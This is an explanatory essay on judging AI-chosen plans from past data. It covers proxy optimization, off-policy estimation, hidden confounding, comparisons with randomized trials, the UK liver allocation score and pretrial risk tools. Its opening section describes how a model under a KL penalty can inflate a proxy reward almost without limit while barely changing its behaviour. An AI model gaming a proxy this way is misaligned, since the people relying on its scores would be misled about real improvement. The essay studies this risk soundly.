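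*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a much more general version. In its model, a capable enough agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The paper also proves that for any smaller amount, some proxy gives better results than current practice if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The catastrophe proof concerns an agent that pursues the proxy without limit, which is very different from a system that ranks ten budget plans.

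Developers often limit the search by penalizing a model for moving away from its original behaviour, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains why this penalty can fail. Suppose the original model gets a proxy score above x with probability 1/x². If a new model scores above 10,000 with probability 1%, the divergence is about 0.13 and the average score is at least 100. If it instead scores above a million with probability 1%, the divergence rises only to about 0.22, but the average score is at least 10,000. The model can therefore raise its average score almost without limit while barely changing its usual behaviour, and if the extreme scores are errors, that increase reflects no real improvement.

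The paper shows that a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, keeps the inflation within a limit because it penalizes shifts towards very rare outcomes more heavily. That guarantee wouldn't apply to this example, because extreme scores don't become rare fast enough. A limit on inflation also doesn't show that the chosen plan does any good.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where more optimization starts to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a fixed limit on it. Their premise fits the example of the three answers, where four attempts were better than 100 but only someone who knew the true quality could have known that. The case for a limit is weaker if people can check results along the way, for example by grading a sample of the winning answers and stopping when their quality starts to fall. The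 region can't do this with plans that nobody has tried, so it has more reason to keep the list short and ask for a separate estimate of the winner.

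## How far estimates from past data miss the truth

A separate estimate of the winning plan, made from new records, removes the bias that comes from choosing it. But if those records come from the same hospitals, the new surgeon's work will make the screening units look just as good again. Errors like this don't depend on how many plans the region compared, so more careful selection can't remove them.

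### Long sequences of decisions

The region's screening data involved one decision per district per round. Many systems instead make linked decisions about the same person, such as changing a drug dose every few hours. Importance weighting then multiplies together one ratio per step.

Suppose past officials chose between two actions by flipping a coin at each of 20 steps, and an AI now proposes a fixed plan for all 20. A past record has a one in two chance of matching the plan at each step, so its chance of matching at every step is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A record that matches at every step gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other record gets a weight of zero.

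If the plan always works, and a success scores one and a failure zero, the correct estimate is one. With 10,000 records, there is a 99% chance that none match, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 1% chance that one matches, which gives an estimate of about 105. These average out to one over many repetitions, but no single estimate is useful. Jiang and Xie note that the variance of this method grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though a moderately large set of random choices seems like enough to evaluate any policy.

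Analysts often divide by the total weight instead of the number of records, which keeps the estimate between zero and one but introduces a bias. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) explains that with a single record, the estimate is just the old policy's result. It moves towards the new policy's value only as records accumulate.

The problem is much milder when the new policy is close to the old one. If the new policy only changes each coin flip to 60:40, the AI needs roughly 2.2 times as many records as a direct test would. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) describes research that keeps variance low by studying only small changes to current practice. This approach suits a company adjusting a setting, but not a region considering a programme it has never run.

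Another solution is to assume that a patient's current condition captures everything that matters about the past. The analyst can then learn what each action does in each condition, without matching whole sequences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated home visits to struggling families and found that the variance of the weights in one such method grew far more slowly than exponentially. But the method requires records that describe each family's condition completely.

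### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of weighting past outcomes, an analyst can fit a model that predicts the outcome of each action. Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts with the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct the model's errors:

estimate = predicted outcome under the new policy + [new(a | x) / old(a | x)] × (actual outcome − predicted outcome of action a)

The analyst averages this over all the records. Suppose similar districts average four deaths when they get a screening unit, and the old policy sent one 25% of the time. The analyst wants to know the average number of deaths if every district got a unit. The table shows each method's average estimate when the model or the assumed probability is wrong.

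| Model's prediction | Assumed chance of a unit | Model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (right) | 25% (right) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 (wrong) | 25% (right) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 (right) | 50% (wrong) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 (wrong) | 50% (wrong) | 6 | 2 | 5 |

In the last row, the assumed probability is twice the true one, so the weights are half as large as they should be and correct only half of the model's error. The remaining error is the product of the two mistakes. If the model and the weights were each off by 10%, the combined estimate would be off by about 1%. Over 500 runs of the home-visit simulation, the bias was indistinguishable from zero when only the model or only the weights were wrong, but clearly present when both were.

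The method protects against a mistake in one of these two calculations, but not against a cause that the records omit. If the surgeon reduced deaths in the district that got a unit, the estimate will be wrong even if the model describes the recorded deaths perfectly and the probabilities match how often units went to such districts.

It doesn't make the estimate for the 20-step plan reliable either. Jiang and Li show that if outcomes vary by chance, the estimate's variance can stay large even when the model's predictions are as good as possible. The remaining chance variation in one matching record is still multiplied by a million.

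Relying on the model alone avoids these huge weights. But Hanna and colleagues warn that if the model can't represent the real process, its estimate converges to a wrong value as the data grow. A confidence interval computed from the same model would then narrow around that wrong value.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known example of hidden confounding in medical AI. A project in the 1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

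In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of their low risk scores would have taken away the care that made those scores low.

The model correctly predicted which patients would die under existing care, but the hospital needed to know which would die if sent home. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers chose a less accurate one to use with patients because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned.

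They noticed the mistake because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An estimate that screening saves three lives doesn't raise the same suspicion, because it is the result people hope for.

### How little confounding it takes

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. One common measure of that strength, Λ (lambda, unrelated to the extra weight on harm), is the largest factor by which unrecorded facts could raise or lower someone's odds of treatment, compared with others whose records look the same. A value of one means no hidden confounding.

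Suppose 60 of 100 people screened are alive ten years later, compared with 50 of 100 similar people who weren't screened. Screening seems to raise survival by ten percentage points. But suppose the 200 people were of two kinds that the records don't distinguish.

| | Screened | Not screened | Odds of screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong people, who live either way | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Frail people, who die either way | 40 | 50 | 0.8 |

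Screening makes no difference to anyone in this example. The odds of screening were even overall, so the hidden difference changed nobody's odds by more than a factor of 1.25. At a Λ of 1.5, the same records are compatible with screening that kills as many as 17 of the 200 people. In that case, 33 of the screened people would have died without screening instead of 40, and 60 of the unscreened people would have died with it instead of 50.

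These figures would be the same for two million people with the same percentages. A larger benefit takes a larger Λ to reduce to zero. If 80% of the screened people had survived instead of 60%, Λ would have to be 2.5.

An analyst can't determine Λ from the records, but can get a sense of its scale by leaving out a known factor, such as age, and seeing how much the odds of screening change. If leaving out age alone changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, it would be unwise to trust a result that fails at Λ = 1.25.

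### Changed conditions and spillovers

Importance weights don't correct for changes in an action's effect. Suppose a new drug cures half of the people whose cancers doctors find late. Early detection then saves only half as many lives, so a screening programme that would once have saved three people saves 1.5. An estimate based on records from before the drug would still be three.

Most methods also assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else, which screening could easily violate. If every suspicious result goes to the same biopsy clinic, a programme covering the whole region could delay the diagnosis of people who already have symptoms. If screening saved three lives but the delays caused two deaths, the net gain of one would only offset the patient's death. Past rounds with one or two units might never have filled the clinic, so their data might not show these delays.

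Spillovers can bias a randomized trial too. If a job-training course helps its students get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the control group, the trial will show a benefit even though the course creates no jobs.

### Job training

Researchers can test these methods where they know the right answer, such as in a simulation, where they can run the new policy. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), for example, does this with ten policies for each of several simulated robots. It measures how far off each method's estimates are, whether they rank the policies correctly, and how much worse the top-ranked policy is than the best one. But simulations usually have no unrecorded factors that affect both decisions and outcomes, so comparisons with real randomized trials are more informative.

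The classic comparison uses National Supported Work, a US programme from the 1970s that used a lottery to decide which people with very poor job prospects would get up to a year of job training. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys and tried to recover the trial's results using the statistical methods of the time. His estimates varied widely and were often far from the trial's.

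Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with modern methods, including doubly robust ones. They focused on 185 trained men. According to the trial, the training raised these men's earnings by $1,794 a year. The trained men earned $8,497 less than 15,922 men from one survey, mainly because the surveyed men were older, better educated and more often employed. After adjustment, all the estimates were positive and several were close to $1,794.

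Despite this apparent success, a second survey gave estimates from $4 to $2,420. The researchers then improved overlap by removing men who had no close counterpart in the other group. This brought the estimates closer together, but they were all negative, while the trial's figure for the same kind of men was $306. The standard errors were large, so chance could explain the difference. Still, the agreement between methods showed only that they adjusted for the same recorded facts.

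Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimates an effect known to be zero. They estimated the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The lottery data correctly gave a figure close to zero, but every method that used survey data gave a large loss. This suggests that the close match with $1,794 was partly luck. The region could similarly check whether the screening units seem to have reduced deaths in the years before they arrived.

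Estimates for particular kinds of people were much less accurate than the average estimates. In the trial data, the estimated effect of training ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817, depending on a man's characteristics. In the first survey, it ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, and more than a quarter of the men appeared to lose from training. An AI that used the survey estimates to decide who should get a place would turn away many men who would benefit from training, even though its average estimate was about right.

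### Advertising

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether better data solves the problem. It used 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of 7.3 million users each and more than 5,000 facts about each user. The researchers set aside the control groups and compared users who saw an ad with eligible users who didn't. Their better method was double machine learning, a form of doubly robust estimation that uses flexible prediction models.

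| What the ad was meant to increase | Median increase in the trials | Median estimate without the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% |

The estimate differed significantly from the trial's result in about 75% of 1,673 comparisons. An advertiser who needed a 10% rise in purchases to break even on a typical campaign would have gone ahead and lost money. Still, adjustment brought the estimate closer to the truth than a raw comparison did in about four out of five cases.

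Gordon and colleagues attribute these errors more to the data than to the model. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and the result depends on details that Facebook doesn't store. An AI that allocates health budgets could create the same problem for whoever evaluates it later. It should therefore record the information behind each choice and the probability it gave to each option.

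### Drug trials

Observational studies do better in medicine. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used US insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials, copying each trial's rules about whom to include, which treatments to compare and which outcomes to count. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report a correlation of 0.82 between the trial results and the claims results. In one diabetes trial, the drug cut the rate of heart attacks and similar events by 13%. The claims data showed a 43% reduction before adjustment and an 18% reduction after.

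The project chose trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, so its results are close to a best case. The claims data led to the same conclusion about statistical significance as the trial in 94% of the 16 trials that the project could imitate closely, and in 56% of the other 16. The worst failure was IMPACT, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease. The trial found 15% fewer flare-ups with the inhaler, but the claims data showed 13% more. Both confidence intervals excluded zero effect, so anyone who relied on the claims data would have been confident that a helpful treatment was harmful.

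Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 comparisons, drawn from 49 studies, between randomised trials and observational analyses designed to imitate them. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the closer imitations. On average, the observational results were neither too high nor too low, but 17% of them differed from the trial result by a factor of more than about 1.4, so someone making a single decision can take little reassurance from the averages.

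In all the reviewed studies, researchers imitated a trial after its results were published, so those results could have influenced their choices or what they published. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 16 observational studies that came out before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated how much the treatments reduced deaths. RCT-DUPLICATE predicted only two trials in advance, and its estimates agreed with both.

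Estimates from past data may be more accurate in medicine than in advertising because doctors often choose between two similar drugs for reasons that have little to do with a patient's prospects, whereas an advertising system picks the users most likely to respond. The region should therefore find out how officials decided where to send the screening units. If they picked districts that seemed ready to improve, the region's records are more like Facebook's, and estimates based on them may be less accurate.

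### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team trained it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on about 79,000 from other hospitals. It chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours for up to three days. The team trained 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated performance had the highest lower confidence bound.

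The researchers estimated that the system's choices were better on average than the doctors'. They found that patients died least often when their doctors happened to give the doses the system recommended. The second finding is weak evidence for the system, because doctors give very large doses to patients who are already failing. A system that simply recommended moderate doses could show the same pattern.

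*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) used sepsis as an example to raise two questions about studies of this kind: whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors, and how many patients the estimate actually depended on. Even if doctors had followed the recommendation in 80% of four-hour periods, less than 2% of patients would have received the recommended treatment in all 18 periods over three days. Some of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, helped write these guidelines.

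On average, the system recommended less fluid and more use of blood-pressure drugs than patients had received. Two large randomized trials have since tested giving less fluid. In CLASSIC (2022), with 1,554 patients, 42.3% of those who got less fluid died within 90 days, compared with 42.1% of those who got the usual amount. In CLOVERS (2023), with 1,563 patients, the group given less fluid also got blood-pressure drugs earlier. The death rates were 14.0% with less fluid and 14.9% with more, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither trial tested the doses the AI would have chosen for each patient, so they don't show that it was wrong. But they provide no evidence that its average advice would save many lives.

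### Estimates made by language models

Language models can now carry out the whole analysis, including the choice of method. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 on 174 questions about cause and effect, with real datasets from political science papers and statistics textbooks. The model chose the right general approach for 81% of the questions but got every part of the research design right for only 38%. Its most common mistake was leaving out factors it should have adjusted for.

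The model's estimates were better than its designs. They had a median error of 13.5%, and 83% fell within the confidence interval of the reference answer. Only two of the 174 estimates were significantly in the wrong direction. However, the reference answers came from the published analyses, which may be wrong. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

One mistake is more worrying than these figures suggest. In 24 cases, all based on the same study of home visits to young children, the model treated observational data as a randomized trial and adjusted for nothing, apparently because the question used the word "assignment". Yet its median error was only 4% across the group of 40 questions that included these cases. A model can apparently overlook confounding altogether and still give a good answer when the confounding is mild, so a record of accurate estimates doesn't show that it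 would notice the confounding in the surgeon example.

*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tested whether an AI can recognize its own bad estimates. One agent analysed 231 artificial datasets with known answers, and a critic agent used diagnostic checks to reject 39 of the results. The 192 it accepted had smaller errors and more reliable confidence intervals. This is encouraging, but the datasets came from a 2016 competition that gave entrants every confounding factor. The critic could therefore learn to spot poor overlap or a badly fitting model, but the test could not show whether it would notice a missing confounding factor.

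### What a confidence interval leaves out

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, including the extra noise from uneven weights. It leaves out errors from hidden confounding, a model that can't fit the real process, changed conditions and spillovers. It also leaves out uncertainty about groups that the old policy never treated, unless the analyst adds a range for what might happen to them.

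The confidence interval can even fail to reflect sampling error when the estimate depends on only a few records. In the 20-step example, 10,000 records will usually include none that match the plan. Every weight is then zero, so the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero. The interval runs from zero to zero, even though the plan always works.

The comparisons with drug trials give a rough idea of how much wider an interval should be. Of the pairs that Wang and colleagues studied, 79% agreed within the combined margin of error. About 95% would have agreed if sampling luck were the only reason for disagreement. The lower rate is what we would expect if the real errors were typically about 1.6 times as large as the standard errors imply.

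If the same were true of the screening estimate, its standard error would be about 3.1 lives instead of two. Under the same assumptions as before, shrinkage would then reduce the raw estimate of three lives to about 0.9 instead of 1.5, so the region should keep paying for the drug. Among the closer imitations, 87% agreed, which implies errors about 1.3 times as large. The corrected gain would then be about 1.1 lives, and the plan would just pass. The decision could therefore depend on how well the analysts designed the study.

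This calculation treats the hidden errors as extra noise that is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate. In the Facebook experiments, the errors mostly made the ads look more effective than they were. If the errors in the region's records lean the same way, the AI should lower its estimate as well as widen the interval.

### When a trial would settle it

Assigning treatment by lottery removes hidden confounding, but a trial must still be large enough to detect the effect. If a treatment raised survival from 50% to 80%, a trial with about 30 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of showing a benefit in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A few months might be enough if the deaths occurred quickly.

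At the other extreme, the screening programme would reduce deaths from about 14 to 11 among 30,000 people over ten years. A trial with 30,000 people in each group would have a standard error of five lives, compared with two for the region's current estimate, though the surgeon would no longer distort the result. To have an 80% chance of showing that screening saves anyone, the trial would need about 515,000 people in each group. To have the same chance of showing that screening prevents more than the one death it causes, it would need about 1.2 million in each.

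With a staged rollout, the region could learn some things much sooner. If screening sends 1% of people for a biopsy, the first 3,000 people screened will produce about 30 biopsies, enough to see whether the clinic is likely to cope and how many biopsies were unnecessary. If either result is bad enough, the region can stop the rollout without waiting ten years to count deaths.

The region could also draw lots to decide which district gets a unit first. It would lose little by doing so if it couldn't open all the units at once anyway, and comparing whole districts would capture spillovers within each one. But with only three districts, the one with the new surgeon has a one-in-three chance of getting the first unit. The region would have to run the lottery jointly with many other regions before it could rely on chance to separate the unit's effect from the surgeon's.

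## Two public systems that made the trade by formula

A lottery removes hidden confounding, but it doesn't help if researchers measure the wrong outcome. The UK's formula for allocating donor livers has this kind of flaw because it covers only the next five years, although a successful transplant can add decades of life. US courts use other formulas to help decide which defendants to jail before trial to prevent them from hurting anyone. Based on those formulas' predictions, jail appears to do far more harm than it prevents.

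### How the UK ranks liver patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the UK's transplant system, had 781 people on its liver list at the end of March 2025. The charity British Liver Trust describes three goals for choosing among them: need, which means giving priority to the people who will die soonest without a transplant; utility, which means giving it to those who will live longest after one; and benefit, which means giving it to those whose lives a transplant would extend the most.

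Before 2018, livers in the UK went to transplant centres region by region, and each centre chose patients mainly by need. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe the national scheme that replaced this in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Statisticians built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated ranking a separate group of past patients by each model alone and by the two combined, which estimates the benefit of a transplant. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life.

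The national scheme began in March 2018. For each liver, a computer works out a Transplant Benefit Score for every eligible patient:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both figures count only the next five years. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that they depend on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. If the doctors decline it, the offer goes to the next patient on the list.

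The score doesn't apply to every transplant. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed have priority. The scheme covers only livers from donors whose brains have died. If the donor's heart has stopped instead, the nearest transplant centre gets the liver and its doctors choose the patient. A random draw sends about one in ten of the scheme's remaining livers to people with "variant syndromes", whom the scheme ranks mostly by waiting time. One such patient itched so constantly that they could hardly sleep, and a formula that counts only days alive would give little weight to relieving the itch.

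### Fewer deaths on the list

Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell by more than chance could plausibly explain (p < 0.0001). Survival from joining the list also rose (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant got no worse.

The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list. That share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, so patients in at least one year did worse than those before the change. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

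Even the early improvement may not be entirely due to the score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the UK moved from regional to national allocation at the same time. That move alone could have helped very ill patients in regions that used to have too few livers. A comparison of the years before and after 2018 can't separate the effects of the two changes.

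The scheme also shifted livers from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across ages. Someone who wants everyone on the list to face the same risk could count this as a success.

### Why younger patients score lower

In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh published a study of how the score treats age. They took the records of 1,808 patients whom the city's transplant unit had assessed since 2002, filled in missing details with synthetic data, and calculated the scores. The table gives the median for each age group. UKELD measures the severity of liver disease using blood tests.

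| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by this measure, but the older patients' scores were almost twice as high. Most people who get a transplant live at least five years (1,826 days), so the two groups' predictions with a transplant differ by only 26 days, while their predictions without one differ by 598 days. So almost all of the gap in scores comes from how soon each group is expected to die while waiting. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the formula mostly measures need, although its developers had presented the prediction of survival after a transplant as its main advantage.

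The five-year limit excludes most of what a younger patient stands to gain. Suppose an older patient would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 15 years with one, while a younger patient would live 2.4 years without one and 35 years with one.

| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 9.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 20 | 14.3 years | 17.6 years |
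| No limit | 14.3 years | 32.6 years |

The older patient comes first under the five-year limit, even though the younger one would gain more than twice as much over a lifetime. Doubling the limit to ten years wouldn't change the order, because in this example the younger patient comes first only when the formula counts more than 16.7 years. Real survival times vary, and more of the older patients would die within ten years of a transplant, so younger patients would start to benefit at a limit somewhat below 16.7 years.

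The formula's treatment of age may also be a problem. It predicts that younger patients will live three times as long without a transplant as older patients with similar blood results. This could be true, since older people are generally frailer, but the Edinburgh team warned that biases in the waiting-list data might have distorted the predictions. For example, if doctors used to give livers quickly to young patients who were getting worse, the records would rarely show how soon such patients die without a transplant. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the team used for comparison, did not prioritize by age.

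Some older people could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger people needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results are less extreme, but they also suggest that younger patients were at a disadvantage.

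Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year limit would understate the benefit to young patients. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

### Patients with cancer

Another fault in the score took years to come to light. In its first three years, the scheme rarely gave livers to patients with liver cancer, because the formula predicted that someone with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical person who didn't have cancer. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to this prediction in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

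The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective made a similar mistake, but a doctor could find it by reading the model's rules. The liver scheme used one set of equations for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, and each set could look reasonable by itself. Somebody had to enter the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without, and compare the results to find the problem. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the equations came from different groups of patients, and that those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

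Transplant specialists in Leeds and London defended the score in a letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The letter also stressed that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. These are good reasons to give some cancer patients lower priority, but they don't make it plausible that adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient's record should lengthen her predicted survival.

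NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the formula in October 2022, partly to correct this. In April 2025, seven patient organizations were still asking, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), whether the correction had worked. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single model, rather than separate ones, for people with and without the most common liver cancer. This would at least put their benefit scores on the same scale.

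### What the review recommended

A committee reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a charity's response to a draft from that September, describes the main recommendations:

- Base the score on need, including quality of life and clinical facts that UKELD leaves out.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Give extra points to patients with certain diagnoses that the score would otherwise disadvantage.
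- Let patients appeal, and publish a tool that calculates their scores.

In November, statisticians were still examining what the recommendations would do, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The committee had finished by December, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work was moving to implementation. One of the two people in charge is Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter about the implausible predictions for cancer. Patients had some reason to worry about delay, since PSC Support complained that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

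The committee could have kept benefit as the goal and extended the five-year limit. Choosing need instead has a practical advantage, because doctors can predict who will die without a transplant better than they can predict how long someone will live after one. But the British Liver Trust notes that the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant as healthier ones would.

### When somebody must lose

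The region can keep paying for its patient's drug, and a rule that demands strong evidence before the region stops will protect him. A hospital has no such option when one liver arrives and two people need it. Suppose the score predicts that one would gain 1,300 days and the other 1,250, with a standard error of 400 days for each. Nobody could be 95% sure which of them would gain more, and if the hospital waited for that much confidence, the liver would go to waste. It has to follow the higher estimate, draw lots, or choose for some other reason.

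A margin could still apply to the choice between allocation rules, since the old regional system was a natural baseline, and the new scheme might well have met it. Its early results were strong evidence that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but they couldn't show whether the livers were adding as many years of life as possible. Data from more patients would have made the five-year predictions more precise, but the predictions would still have left out survival beyond five years.

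So which benefit the score measures matters more than how confident the predictions are. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims that can conflict, more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. In the example above, the older patient will die within nine months without a transplant, while the younger one can wait more than two years. Giving this liver to the older patient could save both if another is likely to reach the younger patient in time. But the younger patient could lose more than 30 years of life if his score stays too low for an offer until he is too ill for surgery.

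The budget decision could go wrong in the same way, because it counts lives rather than years of life. Suppose the patient is 30 and would live another 40 years on his drug, while each person saved by screening would live another 15. A corrected gain of 1.5 lives would then add 22.5 years, but the patient would lose 40. If the region counted only the next ten years, the patient would lose ten years and screening could add up to 15, so the plan would appear to pass. Shrinking the estimate or demanding a lower confidence bound would not reveal this problem. The region would have to decide whether to maximize lives or years of life saved before asking an AI for a plan.

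### Jail before trial

A court deciding whether to jail someone to prevent a crime can choose to do nothing. US constitutional law allows detention before trial if the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but it doesn't specify how to compare them. Many courts now use tools that predict, mostly from criminal records, how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Mayson (2018) points out in *Dangerous Defendants* that every such tool needs a cutoff for calling someone high risk. In New Jersey, a court may detain a defendant on the tool's recommendation alone.

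Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, worked out the cutoff above which detention would prevent more harm than it causes. To compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, they asked people to imagine both. Stevenson describes the survey in the University of Virginia School of Law's *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*. Respondents chose, for example, between spending a month in jail and being burgled, and their answer determined the length of the jail stay in the next choice. After a few such choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

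| Crime | Time in jail that the median respondent thought equally bad |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day |
| Robbery | 3 days |
| Aggravated assault | 1 month |

By these answers, jailing someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, at least one crime as bad as an aggravated assault. If the person would commit at most one such crime, the court must be almost certain that they would commit it. Among defendants in the highest-risk group of COMPAS, a widely used risk-assessment tool, only 2.5% were arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such arrest. The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* gives the same ratio: jailing 200 people for a month prevents five violent crimes, so the harm done is 40 times the harm prevented.

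Other tools don't do better. Mayson reports that 8.6% of the people the Public Safety Assessment flagged for violence were arrested on a violent charge within six months. If the risk was spread evenly, that is about 1.4% a month, so jailing the people flagged would prevent about one such arrest for every 70 months they spent in jail, counted across all of them.

The break-even rule therefore forbids this kind of detention, even without the stricter views' demands for a confidence margin, extra weight on the harm a court causes, or a ban on jailing the innocent. It would do so even if the predictions were perfectly accurate, because "high risk" only means riskier than other defendants. Someone in the top group can still have a 97.5% chance of not being arrested for a violent crime that month.

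### Objections to the arithmetic

Arrests undercount crime. Like the liver score, the tools predict something easy to record instead of what matters. If police made an arrest for only one in four violent offences, the true rate would be about 10% a month, and a court would have to jail ten people to prevent one offence. The harm would still be ten times the benefit, and the two would be equal only if police made one arrest for every 40 offences. Arrest figures can also be too high, because some people arrested are innocent and some violent charges are for offences less serious than aggravated assault.

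The figures could also be too low because the tools' accuracy can be judged only from defendants who were free, since nobody can see what jailed defendants would have done outside. If judges had already jailed the most dangerous people in each risk group, those left would make the group look safer than it was. This is hidden confounding again, but it would have to be very strong to matter here.

The survey answers may also mislead, because most people have experienced neither jail nor a serious assault, and their choices on a questionnaire have no consequences. But Stevenson and Mayson found similar answers among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime, and little difference by race, gender or class. Researchers writing in Inquest report that people in other surveys of this type also rate even a few days in prison as badly as a serious crime. Asking people to compare the two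 directly also avoids putting a price on each, as researchers usually do when they estimate the cost of crime.

Still, an error in the survey would compound an error in the arrest figures. Suppose police make arrests for one in four offences and a month in jail is really a quarter as bad as an assault. Together, these corrections reduce the ratio of harm to benefit from 40 to 2.5, so detention still does more harm than good. A third correction of the same size would reverse the result.

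Some violent crimes are also much worse than an assault. If one in 100 of the prevented offences would have been a murder, and being murdered is as bad as 40 years in jail, a month's detention would prevent harm equal to about 0.14 months in jail, up from 0.025. That is still far less than the month the defendant spends in jail. Adding both of the earlier corrections raises the figure to about 0.88 months, so detention would do only slightly more harm than it prevents. A court with specific evidence that a defendant planned to kill someone would have a much stronger case for detention than a court with only a score.

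The survey covers only the harm to the person in jail and the victim of the crime. It leaves out public fear and the cost of police and prisons, but Stevenson and Mayson expect both detention and crime to have such effects. It also doesn't consider detention to stop people fleeing before trial, which needs a separate justification.

### Discounting the defendant

Almost 500,000 people were in US jails awaiting trial on any given day when Stevenson and Mayson wrote. Many were probably there because they couldn't afford bail rather than because a court had decided they were dangerous. But Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts and the public also care less about defendants than about possible victims. To justify a month in jail at a 2.5% risk, a court would have to give harm to the defendant one-fortieth the weight of the same harm to a victim. People who think harm caused by the state matters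 more would give the defendant's harm greater weight than the victim's.

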